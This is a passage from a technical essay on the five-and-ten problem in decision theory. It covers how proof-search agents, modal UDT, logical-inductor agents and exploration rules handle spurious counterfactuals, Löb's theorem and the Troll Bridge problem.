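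Line 1 never takes effect if PA is sound, meaning that everything PA proves is true. Suppose PA proved that A does not take the ten. Line 1 would then make A take the ten, so PA would have proved something false. So PA cannot prove this, nor, by the same argument, that A does not take the five.

This rules out spurious conditionals. PA proves "A() = 10 → U() = 10" from the code of U alone. If it also proved "A() = 10 → U() = 0", it would prove that A does not take the ten, which it can't. Line 2 therefore finds 5 for the five and 10 for the ten, in whatever order it searches, and A takes the ten.

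The Löbian argument fails at the step from "it is provable that A takes the five" to "A takes the five". If it were provable that A takes the five, it would also be provable that A does not take the ten, and line 1 would then make A take the ten.

The agent still doesn't need to be told where in the universe its copies are, which is the ability proof search was meant to provide. In Slepnev's own example, Newcomb's problem, PA proves that taking one box brings $1,000,000 and that taking both brings $1,000. The chicken rule ensures that PA proves no other values, so the agent takes one box.

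The argument that line 1 is never triggered assumes that PA is sound, which PA can't prove about itself. As Slepnev confirmed to a reader, the formal system can't prove that its conditionals are the only ones, even though we can see this from outside the system. A is deterministic, but the agent is protected because PA can't rule out either action.

### Why low guesses are dangerous and high ones are not

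Benson-Tilsen's agent has no separate chicken rule, but a designer can get the same effect through the search order, by putting a symbol ∞, which counts as larger than any number, first on the list for every action. If PA proved that the agent avoids some action, the agent would store ∞ for it. The agent would then take some action with ∞ stored. Since it stores ∞ only for actions it provably avoids, PA would have proved something false. So no such proof exists, and the agent stores only true utilities.

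If there is a largest possible utility, the designer can use it instead of ∞. This is the bottom right case in the table, where the agent first tries 10 for both bills. The agent can then prove a spurious conditional and store 10 as the utility of taking the five, because the tie-break makes it take the ten either way. Benson-Tilsen's remark that the agent proves only correct conditionals therefore holds for ∞ but not always for a largest utility, though the agent still takes the best action.

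The paper's corollary is that only this search order guarantees the best action when the designer knows the possible actions and utilities but not which action brings which utility. Seven of the nine orders in the table lead to the ten, but the table covers only one assignment of utilities to actions. Suppose the agent first tries 0 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. It takes the ten if action 2 brings 10. But if action 1 brings 10 and action 2 brings 5, action 2 dominates action 1, and the agent takes the five.

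To prove the corollary, Benson-Tilsen considers the action with the lowest first-tried utility. If some possible utility is higher, another action might bring that higher utility and would then dominate the first action. The agent would never take the dominated action, even though that action's true utility "may be arbitrarily large".

That last step needs utilities without a ceiling, so it doesn't quite work for a fixed list such as 0, 5 and 10. Checking all nine orders against every assignment of these three utilities to two actions shows that one more order always works. It first tries 10 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. Action 1 can then dominate action 2 only if it really brings 10, so the agent loses nothing by taking it. The paper's phrase "the only way to win" is therefore slightly too strong for a short fixed list. It also applies only to this class of agents. An agent that replaces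 A() by a constant and runs the universe needs no such rule, though it has the trouble with copies described earlier.

Slepnev pointed out this asymmetry between high and low guesses in 2010. If the formal system is sound, the agent can't be wrong about the payoff of the action it takes, so it can lose money only by underestimating the payoff of the other action.

### Searching from the best outcome down

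A later design makes this asymmetry the basis of the search. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, present it as a simple way to specify updateless decision theory:

```
A():
    for each possible outcome o, from best to worst:
        for each action a:
            if PA proves (A() = a → U() = o), return a
    return a default action
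```

In the five-and-ten problem, A starts with the outcome 10. Suppose it first checks whether "A() = 5 → U() = 10" is provable. PA can prove this only if it proves that A does not take the five. But if the sentence were provable, A would take the five at once, so PA would have proved something false. The sentence is therefore not provable. A next checks "A() = 10 → U() = 10", finds that it is provable, and takes the ten before checking whether the ten brings 0.

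*Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, 2017) gives an equivalent design in provability logic, a logic for reasoning about □ without the details of arithmetic. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) had used this logic to study "modal agents", which choose according to what they can prove about their opponents. With this logic, a computer can work out what such agents do without an oracle, and Barasz and colleagues checked their results this way. People usually call the version for a single agent in a universe "modal UDT".

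Slepnev commented under the post that the chicken rule had disappeared from this version, and that he couldn't remember why it had ever been necessary. Fallenstein replied that the 2011 agent looks for only one utility per action and may find a low one first, whereas modal UDT checks every action against the best outcome before considering anything worse. That fits Benson-Tilsen's result, since starting from the best outcome amounts to trying the highest utility first for every action. The chicken rule is still there, but the search order now serves the same purpose.

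Fallenstein also corrected Slepnev's description of what the design achieves. Spurious conditionals can still be provable. If A asks about the ten before the five, it takes the ten on its first question, so PA proves that A does not take the five and therefore also proves "A() = 5 → U() = 10". This is harmless because A has already reached the best outcome. The correct claim is that the agent either gets the best possible outcome or finds no spurious conditionals.

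Soares and Fallenstein point out that this protection covers only the agent's reasoning about itself. Suppose three actions, High, Med and Low, lead to utilities 3, 2 and 1, and we use the same search to advise a program that always returns Low. PA proves that the program does not return Med, so it also proves that if the program returns Med, the utility is 3. A search that considers Med before High will therefore recommend Med. If modal UDT found such a spurious proof that one of its own actions leads to the best outcome, it would take that action and make the proof's conclusion false. The program here returns Low whatever the search recommends, so the conclusion about Med is never refuted.

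So the search order protects one agent from the wrong counterfactual without supplying the right one. *Third-person counterfactuals* adds a check: an action leads to an outcome if PA proves the conditional and does not prove that the agent avoids the action. If PA does prove that the agent avoids it, the definition gives no answer, which is better than a wrong one. It also gives no answer if PA can't settle which outcome would follow. When every action leads to some outcome in this sense, the post calls the pair of agent and universe "fully informative" and shows that modal UDT then takes the best action according to these conditionals.

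### What the protection costs

Benson-Tilsen shows that agents of this class need the chicken rule or something equivalent, but is unhappy with it because the agent seems to be "deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge". A deterministic program with its complete source code and an oracle for PA should be able to work out what it is about to do. This one can't, because its designer has made it act differently whenever it finds a proof of what it will do.

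It is also unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own code, a question Benson-Tilsen leaves open. The rule never fires, so deleting it may look harmless, but without it the agent is again open to spurious proofs.

The rule checks only for proofs about actions, but with an oracle it works even when the trouble starts with a proof about something else. Imagine an agent that always pictures the number on a bill just before taking it, and pictures no other number. Someone could prove from its code that it will picture only a 5, without first proving anything about which bill it takes. If it took the ten, it would also picture a 10, which is a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction, including that the ten is worthless. But the same facts also prove that the agent does not take the ten, and the oracle reports every provable sentence, however roundabout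 the proof.

The objection is stronger against an agent with a limited search. Such an agent could prove the bad conditional within its limit but miss the longer proof that it does not take the ten. To be safe, it would have to search further in line 1 than in line 2, far enough to combine a wrong conditional with the correct one. This would make an already hopelessly slow search even slower.

### A problem that defeats modal UDT

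Call a decision problem fair if the outcome depends only on which action the agent takes, not on how it chose that action. Fallenstein, Soares and Kenny Easwaran proved that for every provably fair problem, adding some finite set of true axioms to PA lets modal UDT get the best outcome any agent could get. The extra axioms are needed because PA alone may be too weak to prove what the actions lead to.

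The follow-up to *Third-person counterfactuals* describes a problem outside the reach of this result. With the utilities of the two bills, it looks like this:

```
U():
    if A() = 5, return 5
    if A() = 10:
        if PA proves (A() ≠ 10), return 0
        otherwise, return 10
```

The penalty for taking the ten applies only if PA proves that the agent does not take it. PA is sound, so it never proves this about an agent that does take the ten. Any agent that takes the ten therefore gets ten dollars, even if it does so without thinking, but modal UDT takes the five.

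The proof uses Löb's theorem again. The sentence to prove is "if A takes the ten, then PA proves that A does not take the ten".

1. Suppose PA proves this sentence.
2. U returns 0 in exactly the case it describes, so PA proves "A() = 10 → U() = 0".
3. PA also proves "A() = 5 → U() = 5" from the code of U, so A's search stops there at the latest. A can therefore take the ten only if PA proves that the ten brings 10, or that it brings 5.
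4. Either of these, together with line 2, proves that A does not take the ten.
5. So if A takes the ten, PA proves that it does not. This is the sentence whose provability line 1 supposed, and by Löb's theorem PA proves it.

PA therefore proves that taking the ten brings 0. If A took the ten anyway, PA would by line 5 have proved something false. So A takes the five.

This is worse than the failures in the table, because there the low value rested on a proof that the agent avoids the ten. PA has no such proof here, since if it did, it would also prove that taking the ten brings 10, and A would have taken the ten when its search reached the best outcome. The check in *Third-person counterfactuals* doesn't detect a problem either. Under that check, the case counts as fully informative, the ten "leads to" 0, and A's choice counts as the best.

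The trouble comes from the situations in which PA's conditionals are tested. PA proves a sentence only if it holds in every model of PA, that is, every structure that satisfies the axioms. The ordinary whole numbers are one model. Others contain additional "numbers", some of which count within the model as codes for proofs of false sentences. Modal UDT actually takes the five, so it takes the ten only in these other models, where a "proof" that it refuses the ten has triggered its built-in chicken rule. The agent therefore judges the ten only by these cases, which are exactly the models in which U returns 0.

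The problem is in fact fair, because every agent that takes the ten gets 10 and every agent that takes the five gets 5, but PA can't prove this. For the agent that always takes the ten, "U returns 10" is equivalent to the consistency of PA, which PA can't prove if PA is consistent. A defender of modal UDT could still call the problem unfair because U inspects what is provable about the agent, and every decision theory fails in some universe built to punish it. But those universes penalise the agent whichever action it takes, while in this one the agent would have got the ten dollars by taking the ten.

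Using a stronger system than PA does not solve the problem, since one can write an analogous universe for that system. Changing the decision rule would not help with every problem of this type either. Suppose an agent can take action a or b in each of two universes. The first rewards the agent if PA proves that it takes a, and the second if PA proves that it takes b. An agent that always takes a succeeds in the first, and one that always takes b succeeds in the second, but no agent that chooses solely by what PA proves about its universe can succeed in both.

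If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so such an agent would get the same answers in both universes and act alike in them. Therefore, if the agent takes a in the first and b in the second, PA is consistent, and PA can prove this implication. To be rewarded in both universes, the agent needs PA to prove that it takes these two actions. PA would then prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it can do only if it is inconsistent.

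## Does the problem go away when the agent reasons with probabilities?

In most theories of rational choice, the agent assigns a probability to each possible outcome and takes the action with the highest expected utility, without proving anything. This avoids some of the trouble with Löb's theorem. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when an agent would keep deciding in the same way over time. It notes that Löb's theorem is a serious obstacle for agents that must prove their actions meet some standard, but not for agents that reason probabilistically. The five-and-ten problem is harder to avoid, because an agent can undervalue the ten even when Löb's theorem plays no role.

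### Dividing zero by zero

An agent that follows evidential decision theory values the ten by its expected utility given that it takes the ten. That requires conditional probabilities:

$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(B \text{ and } A)}{P(A)}$$

Suppose the agent is certain that it will take the five. Then "I take the ten" has probability 0, and so does "I take the ten and get ten dollars". As Demski and Garrabrant point out, the conditional probability of getting ten dollars given that the agent takes the ten is then 0/0, so the agent has no value for the ten.

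A standard Bayesian agent can't easily avoid the problem, because the theory assumes that the agent assigns probability 1 to every logical truth. What a program returns on given inputs is a logical truth, so an agent that knows its own source code and inputs is certain of its action before it compares the options.

A designer could stipulate a value for the conditional probabilities that are undefined because the condition has probability 0. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) sets them all to 1, on the principle that anything follows from a contradiction. If the agent gives probability 0 to taking the ten, then "I get ten dollars" and "I get nothing" both have probability 1 given that it takes the ten, so the stipulation has the same defect as the material conditional.

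### Why a little uncertainty is not enough

No real agent should be completely certain of its action, since its hardware might fail. The probability of taking the ten is then above zero, so the division is defined. But the result may be a bad guide to choice.

Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that must choose between two paths. The agent is confident that it almost always goes left. It could go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and in that case it would be insane, which would have many other bad consequences. So the agent expects going right to be terrible.

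Some invented figures show how this works. Say that left is worth 5 and that right would be worth 10 to a healthy agent. One time in a million a cosmic ray sends the agent right, and the damaged agent ends up with −100. Then

$$P(-100 \mid \text{right}) = \frac{0.000001}{0.000001} = 1$$

and going right has an expected utility of −100. The amount of uncertainty cancels out. If cosmic rays struck a thousand times as often, the numerator and denominator would both be a thousand times larger, and the agent would still expect −100.

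This estimate is accurate as a forecast, because things do end badly whenever this agent goes right. But it doesn't describe what would happen if a healthy agent decided to go right. If the agent goes left because of the estimate, all four conditions hold. The agent knows that it goes right only when damaged, which lowers its estimate of how well going right would turn out. The low estimate makes it keep going left, so its only evidence about going right still comes from damaged agents.

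Uncertainty about the situation doesn't help much either. Demski and Garrabrant observe that an agent that is only 95% sure it faces the two bills can still have the usual problem within that 95%.

### Probabilities from a market

The cosmic-ray story describes a pattern of reasoning but doesn't specify an agent. To work out a concrete case, we need an agent that assigns definite probabilities to sentences about its own code. A logical inductor can supply these probabilities.

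A logical inductor assigns probabilities to the sentences of a formal language and revises them day by day as a theorem prover slowly produces theorems. On any given day, it can assign probabilities below 1 to true sentences, including sentences about what the agent will do. Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as a market in which a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. The traders are efficient programs that trade shares based on the prices. The market counts as a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

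This requirement implies many good properties, including provability induction. If a fast program can list theorems, one for each day, then the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, often long before the theorem prover reaches that theorem. Otherwise, a trader could keep buying underpriced shares and profit without limit. Similarly, if the program lists disprovable sentences, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches $0.

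Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee that a logical inductor's probabilities conditional on a disproved sentence are reasonable. If an agent takes the five, "the agent takes the ten" is such a sentence. For comparison, a mathematician who was asked in 1993 what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false would have talked about elliptic curves. Now that the theorem has been proved, anything follows logically from assuming it is false, including that 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues would like a good reasoner to keep giving the answer about elliptic curves.

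### The rich trader

Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, shows how this gap can cost an agent the ten dollars. The agent faces the two bills every day. On day n it consults a logical inductor and chooses as follows:

$$U_n = \frac{A_n}{10} \qquad A_n = \begin{cases} 5 & \text{if } \mathbb{E}_n(U_n \mid A_n = 5) > \mathbb{E}_n(U_n \mid A_n = 10) \\ 10 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

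Here 𝔼ₙ is the expected value according to the prices on day n. The five is worth 0.5 and the ten is worth 1, because the inductor's expected values run from 0 to 1. One would hope that the agent eventually settles on the ten. But for some logical inductors it settles on the five:

1. One trader starts out with most of the money in the market.
2. Every day this trader bets that the five, if taken, is worth about 0.5, and that the ten, if taken, is worth about 0. Each bet lapses if the agent doesn't take the action in question.
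3. No other trader has enough money to move the prices much, so these become the market's expected values.
4. The agent compares 0.5 with 0 and takes the five.
5. The bets on the five were accurate and the bets on the ten lapse. The trader has lost nothing and does the same the next day.

In a comment under the post, Sam Eisenstat explains that traders can build such conditional bets out of ordinary shares. Suppose a share in "the agent takes the ten" costs 2 cents, and the rich trader has pushed the price of a share in "the agent takes the ten and U is 1" down to 0.02 cents. Dividing the second price by the first gives a 1% chance that the ten, if taken, is worth 1. If its only other possible value is 0, the ten has an expected value of 0.01 at these prices.

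At these prices the trader sells 1,000 shares in the longer sentence for a total of 20 cents and buys 10 shares in the shorter one for the same amount, so the position costs nothing.

| | If the agent takes the five | If the agent takes the ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 shares sold | Trader owes $0 | Trader owes $1,000 |
| 10 shares bought | Trader receives $0 | Trader receives $10 |
| Rich trader's result | $0 | −$990 |
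| Result for anyone who took the opposite side | $0 | +$990 |

A market corrects its errors by moving money from traders who are wrong to traders who are right. Here no money moves, so a trader who knows exactly what the ten is worth can bet on it every day without making any money.

The trader also needs its stake back before it can bet again, since the bet might still lose until the theorem prover establishes what the agent did. Garrabrant therefore assumes that the prover settles each day's action and payoff by the following day. If the prover is slower, the trader can use the same trick on days that are further apart.

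### How the market can know the payoff and still get it wrong

"If the agent takes the ten, U is 1" follows immediately from the definition of U, so by provability induction the market must come to assign it a probability near 1. How can the market then value the ten at 0.01?

That "if" is again the material conditional, which is false only when the agent takes the ten and does not get 1. At the prices above, the market gives that case a probability of 1.98%. It therefore gives a probability of 98.02% to "if the agent takes the ten, U is 1", while also giving the ten an expected value of 0.01.

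Provability induction requires the 98.02% to rise towards 100%, but the market can achieve that by lowering the probability of taking the ten. Suppose that probability falls to one in a million, and the probability of taking the ten and getting 1 falls to one in a hundred million. The market is now more than 99.9999% sure of the conditional, and the expected value of taking the ten is still 0.01. Garrabrant doesn't include this step, but it explains how the error can last forever in a market that learns every relevant theorem.

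Of the four conditions, condition 1 holds because "the agent takes the five" is a theorem each day, which makes the market nearly certain that the agent takes the five. Conditions 3 and 4 also hold, because the low estimate leads the agent to refuse the ten, and refusing it cancels the only bets that could correct the estimate.

Condition 2 is less straightforward. The low estimate comes from the rich trader, but it can persist only because the market is nearly certain that the agent won't take the ten. If the market kept a 10% probability on the ten, provability induction would force the ten's expected value up towards 1. So the agent's information about its own action keeps the estimate low, but it doesn't produce the estimate by itself, whereas for program A it does.

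The agent acts on prices and the argument doesn't use Löb's theorem, so this is a counterexample to the claim that only agents that choose by searching for proofs can fail in this way. However, it shows only that some logical inductor fails, not that most do. Another commenter, William_S, asked whether a single trader with most of the wealth represents the real difficulty. Eisenstat replied that the dynamics of logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so one often has to consider the worst case. Eisenstat expects problems found this way to correspond to real ones in superintelligent agents, but calls that a difficult question. Benson-Tilsen similarly wrote that a scheme for learning counterfactuals with a logical inductor "probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals".

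### Eisenstat's repair

Slepnev also pointed out in a comment on the post that agents with a halting oracle can manage without the chicken rule, and took this as a sign that the problem comes from the approximation rather than from what is being approximated. Eisenstat agreed that ideas about provability can solve this instance. The inductor needs two extra properties: its probabilities must obey the rules of propositional logic (those for "and", "or" and "not") every day, and it must give probability 1 to whatever the theorem prover has already proved.

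The comment doesn't include a derivation, but there is a short one. The theorem prover can quickly prove "if the agent takes the ten, U is 1". Once it has, "the agent takes the ten and U is not 1" must have a probability of exactly 0, so "the agent takes the ten and U is 1" is exactly as probable as "the agent takes the ten". Dividing one by the other gives 1, even if both are one in a million, so the ten has an expected value of 1 and the agent takes it. An ordinary logical inductor only brings the probability of the false case close to zero, so the result of the division can be far from 1 when the probability of taking the ten is just as close to zero.

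The repair works only if the agent can prove what the ten pays. Eisenstat says the research is really about decision problems where the agent can't prove this with the computing power it has, and must generalise from experience instead. The two bills only illustrate the difficulty. If no theorem fixes the value of the ten, the rich trader can bet as before. Eisenstat thought this was a different kind of problem from the one modal UDT solves and would require new ideas.

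### Making the agent try the ten

William_S suggested giving money to traders who bet that every action has at least some small probability, so that the rich trader would lose its wealth. Eisenstat replied that this wouldn't work because the rich trader's bets lapse unless the agent takes the ten. The agent therefore has to take the ten sometimes, he said, and it isn't enough for the market to give that action some probability.

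Exploration does this. Garrabrant adds two lines to the agent, where ε is a small number such as 0.01:

$$A_n = \begin{cases} 5 & \text{if } P_n(A_n = 5) < \varepsilon \\ 10 & \text{if } P_n(A_n = 10) < \varepsilon \\ 5 & \text{if } \mathbb{E}_n(U_n \mid A_n = 5) > \mathbb{E}_n(U_n \mid A_n = 10) \\ 10 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The new lines serve the same purpose as the chicken rule does for proof-search agents. Whenever the market assigns too high a probability to the agent not taking the ten, the agent takes it. The market therefore can't predict which days these will be, even though the agent doesn't toss a coin. Each time this happens, the rich trader's bets are settled. With the position in the table, that trader loses $990, and traders who valued the ten correctly gain. As a result, the agent takes the ten on all but about a fraction ε of days.

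The explorations have to be unpredictable. If an agent explored on every hundredth day, a rich trader could value the ten correctly on those days and at nothing on the other 99. The agent would then take the five on every ordinary day, despite having tried the ten many times, so the trader's false bets would always lapse. Demski and Garrabrant point out more generally that an agent that knows it isn't about to explore can treat the present case as different from the ones it explored, and so fail to apply what it learned. They recommend a rule like the one above, under which an agent that is too sure which action it will take takes a different one.

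### What exploration costs

The agent must sometimes take actions that it has good reason to avoid. With two bills this costs five dollars at most. But Garrabrant warns that it could be disastrous for an agent that makes many different decisions. If each of 1,000 decisions includes a ruinous option, and the agent takes that option with a probability of 0.1% each time, the chance of ruin is about 63%. (Exploration in trained policies comes up again later.)

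Exploration has another drawback, which would remain even if every action were safe. The agent can now take an action either because it looks best or because the exploration rule was triggered, and the consequences may depend on which it was. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer wants someone with too much integrity to steal, and is an excellent judge of character or can read the agent's source code. Stealing might be profitable as a rare exploration, because the interviewer may not foresee it or may see no point in punishing a one-off theft. But an agent that steals as a policy looks untrustworthy. By exploring, the agent learns the value of an unexpected theft, which is the wrong figure to use in deciding whether to adopt a policy of stealing.

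Garrabrant describes the same effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the agent plays against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it. Suppose both start by cooperating and get 2 each. When the agent explores by defecting, the opponent doesn't foresee it and still cooperates, so the agent gets 3. The agent learns to defect. The opponent gradually learns to expect this and defects too, so both end up with 1.

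In a variant of the two bills, the agent also gets a large reward if the market expects it to take the five:

$$U_n = \frac{A_n + 100 \cdot P_n(A_n = 5)}{1000}$$

This is close to Newcomb's problem, except that the predictor has exactly the same beliefs as the agent. With ε at 0.01, the payoffs are roughly these:

| | Market 99% sure of the five | Market 99% sure of the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the five | 0.104 | 0.006 |
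| Agent takes the ten | 0.109 | 0.011 |

Taking the ten gives the agent 0.005 more than taking the five, whatever the market predicts. The market can't predict when the agent will explore, so exploring doesn't change the market's prediction, and the agent learns only that the ten is better. It settles on the ten and gets about 0.011, while an agent that usually took the five would get more than nine times as much.

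Causal decision theorists wouldn't call this a mistake, since the prediction is already fixed when the agent acts. Garrabrant counts it as a failure because the agent misses the larger reward. The problem depends on the predictor being weak. A much stronger predictor could foresee when the agent would explore, and taking the five would then bring the large reward even on those days.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues later proved a related result for value-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns how much reward to expect from its actions. In Newcomb-like problems, such an agent can settle on a policy only if no other action would do better, given that the agent follows that policy. "Always take the five" fails this requirement because an agent known to follow it would gain by taking the ten.

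### Testing promises instead of estimating counterfactuals

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, agree that maximising expected utility with a logical inductor fails for the reason Garrabrant gave, and that randomising would fix it. They accept that artificial agents can nearly always randomise in practice, but they find it odd for a theory of rational choice to require this and want to avoid it.

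Their own theory does without estimates of what untaken actions would have brought. It judges an agent over an endless series of decisions with rewards between 0 and 1. In each round the agent chooses an option and estimates its reward. It also has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. A "boundedly rational inductive agent" must meet two requirements:

- **No overestimation.** In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it gets.
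- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by doing what it recommends. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

One of the paper's theorems applies to the two bills, though the paper doesn't discuss them. Suppose the five is worth 0.5 and the ten is worth 1, and consider the hypothesis "take the ten and get 1". An agent that always takes the five and estimates 0.5 is rejecting a hypothesis that promises more than its estimate in every round, so it must test the hypothesis. Every test gives a reward of exactly 1, so the agent never gets a reason to reject the hypothesis. It must therefore raise its estimate to 1 in all but finitely many rounds. Since it may not overestimate, its average reward must also approach 1,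 which requires taking the ten almost always.

A hypothesis that the ten pays nothing can't stop the agent from taking it, because low predictions of reward don't influence its choice and the agent tests any high ones. Benson-Tilsen's proof-search agents avoided the problem for a similar reason when they looked first for a proof that they could get the highest utility.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that a computable agent can meet both requirements by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its wealth. The highest bidder picks the action, pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so one that starts with nothing can eventually afford to bid. A hypothesis that is right about the ten can then win an auction, have the agent take the ten, and earn money from it, which it could not do in the market.

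The hypothesis in favour of the ten may take a very long time to outbid a rival. In the paper's example allowance, the hypothesis in position i on the list receives 1/(n·i²) in round n. If the rival keeps bidding 0.5 for the five, a hypothesis that is second on the list can outbid it after four rounds, but one that is tenth needs about 3 × 10²¹ rounds.

The theory also keeps some of the drawbacks of exploration, because agents must test even hypotheses that predict a high reward for a ruinous action. In the standard Newcomb's problem, these agents learn to take one box, because the theorem covers any option that reliably pays a known amount when the agent takes it. In Garrabrant's variant, though, the payoff for taking the five depends on what the market expects, and the highest guaranteed payoff is the 0.01 from taking the ten.

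## Do the repairs bring back the same mistake?

The chicken rule and exploration both protect an agent by sometimes making it act for no good reason. Sam Eisenstat found a decision problem where this matters, because the payoff depends on why the agent acted. Abram Demski wrote it up in 2019 as *Troll Bridge* and credited the story to Tsvi.

An agent wants to cross a bridge that has a troll living under it. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic, and otherwise does nothing. Crossing safely is worth 10, getting blown up is worth −10, and staying is worth 0.

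### The proof that the bridge will blow up

For a proof-search agent that uses PA, the dumb reason is an inconsistency in PA:

```
U():
    if A() = cross:
        if PA proves a contradiction, return −10
        otherwise, return 10
    otherwise, return 0

A():
1   if PA proves (A() = cross → U() = 10), return cross
2   if PA proves (A() = stay → U() = 10), return stay
3   if PA proves (A() = cross → U() = 0), return cross
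4   if PA proves (A() = stay → U() = 0), return stay
5   otherwise, return stay
```

The agent A is modal UDT, which searches from the best outcome down, so it takes the ten in the ordinary five-and-ten problem. Let S be the sentence "A() = cross → U() = −10".

1. Suppose PA proves S, and suppose A crosses.
2. A crosses only at line 1 or line 3 of its code, so PA also proves that crossing brings 10, or that it brings 0.
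3. Crossing can't bring both −10 and something else, so PA proves that A does not cross.
4. PA therefore proves every conditional that begins "if A crosses", including the one in line 1. PA can confirm that it has this proof, and the code tells it that A then crosses. So PA proves that A crosses.
5. PA has now proved that A crosses and that it doesn't, so PA is inconsistent.
6. The troll blows up the bridge, and U returns −10.
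7. So if PA proves S, then S is true. PA can carry out this whole argument, and by Löb's theorem it proves S.

The post moves straight from the clash between two payoffs to the inconsistency of PA. A commenter supplied step 4, which fills the gap.

PA also proves that staying brings 0. It can't prove any of the sentences in lines 1 to 3, because a proof of any one of them would lead to a proof of something false about what A does. A therefore reaches line 4 and stays.

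Demski doesn't blame the agent for not crossing. A proof-search agent crosses only if it can prove that crossing is good, which here would require proving that PA is consistent, and by Gödel's theorem it can't do that. But the agent's reasoning about the bridge seems wrong. We would expect it to be unsure what would happen if it crossed, but it has proved that the bridge would blow up. It also reasons as if it could make PA inconsistent by crossing.

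This first version comes close to meeting the four conditions but fails condition 3. Although the estimate of −10 is spurious, A would have stayed without it, because A had no proof that crossing brings 10.

### The version with two bills

Eisenstat's original example, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, has no troll. One action yields 5, and the other yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes the second action if PA proves that it yields 10, and otherwise takes the first. PA proves that taking the second action would yield 0.

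Eisenstat's example was aimed at a proposal by Garrabrant to tell real counterfactuals from spurious ones by the length of their proofs. Roughly, under this proposal, B is what would really happen if A did when "if A, then B" has a short proof and "if A, then not B" has no proof or only a much longer one. In the example, PA proves that the second action brings 0 and has no proof that it doesn't, so the proposal gives the wrong answer.

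Limiting the agent's search sharpens the contrast, because the false counterfactual then has a much shorter proof than the true one. If the agent searches proofs of up to n characters, the proof that the second action brings 0 grows only like log n in length. Any proof that it brings 10 must be longer than n characters, since otherwise the agent would have found it and taken the action.

Eisenstat blames a step that is "causally backwards". In the argument, one assumes that the agent takes the action and infers that its proof search must have succeeded. The inference is valid, like inferring from wet streets that it has rained, but it runs from effect to cause, because the search causes the action. Someone who asks what would happen if they acted differently wants to hold the causes of their action fixed and follow only its effects.

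### An agent that could have weighed the risk

An agent that uses probabilities doesn't need a proof that the bridge is safe. If it thinks its logic is probably consistent, it should be able to accept a small risk and cross. Demski considers an agent that gives probability 0 to whatever its logic refutes, and chooses as follows:

```
if P(cross) = 0, cross
if P(stay) = 0, stay
otherwise, take the action with the higher expected utility
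    (in a tie, stay)
```

The first two lines are a chicken rule. They also ensure that the agent never divides by zero when it calculates an action's expected utility. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first line.

Suppose the agent's logic proves that crossing brings −10, and the agent crosses anyway. Crossing can't have looked better to the agent, since it was certain that crossing brings −10 and staying brings 0. So it crossed because of the first line, and the troll blows up the bridge. Therefore, if the logic proves that crossing brings −10, crossing does bring −10. Löb's theorem turns this into a proof that crossing brings −10, and the agent stays.

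The argument doesn't depend on how bad the explosion is. Demski points out that the agent would still refuse to cross if the explosion reduced its utility by 0.000001 instead of 10.

With 10 to gain and 0.000001 to lose, a cautious agent would cross if it thought the chance of a safe crossing was better than about one in ten million. It would stay only if it were almost certain that its own beliefs were broken. Demski's agent may stay even if it thinks its beliefs are very unlikely to be broken.

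The reason is the same cancellation as in the cosmic-ray story. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that it has wrongly assigned probability 0 to crossing. In that case it crosses, because of the first line. According to the proof, it crosses in no other case. So the probability that it crosses is also 1%, and the probability of an explosion given that it crosses is 1% divided by 1%, or 100%. The result is the same if the chance of error is one in a billion.

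This version meets all four conditions. The agent assumes that it crosses and infers that something has gone wrong with it, which lowers its estimate of the value of crossing. It would have crossed without that lower estimate, and because it stays, "if the agent crosses, it gets −10" is true. The repair has therefore produced another case of the five-and-ten problem. But this case doesn't show that the problem arises without proofs, because the agent's probabilities agree with every proof and the argument needs Löb's theorem.

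Demski compares this to the smoking lesion, a standard objection to evidential decision theory. In that problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion that causes cancer also makes people want to smoke. Evidential decision theory seems to advise against smoking because smoking is evidence of the lesion, and most people find this advice absurd. An inconsistency in the agent's logic corresponds to the lesion. It would make the agent cross, and it would separately make the troll blow up the bridge. The agent refuses to cross because crossing would be evidence of the inconsistency.

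Demski thinks the likeness is deep, because a proof-search agent also treats its actions as observations. It adds "I cross" to what it knows and works out what else must be true. One difference is that the smoking lesion problem stipulates that smokers tend to have the lesion, whereas crossing is a sign of bad logic only because the agent accepts the proof that it should stay.

### From the chicken rule to exploration

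One might hope that an agent that learns from experience would do better. If it crosses now and then at random, it can find out that the bridge is safe. But the troll objects to crossing for any reason other than that crossing is a good idea, and random exploration is such a reason. Demski connects it to the chicken rule through a chain of four rules:

1. **If you prove that you will not take an action, take it.** This is the original chicken rule.
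2. **If you give an action probability 0, take it.** For an agent that gives probability 0 to exactly what it can disprove, this has the same effect as the original.
3. **If you give an action a probability below ε, take it.** An agent has little experience of actions it hardly ever takes, so its estimates for them may be nearly as useless as if they were undefined.
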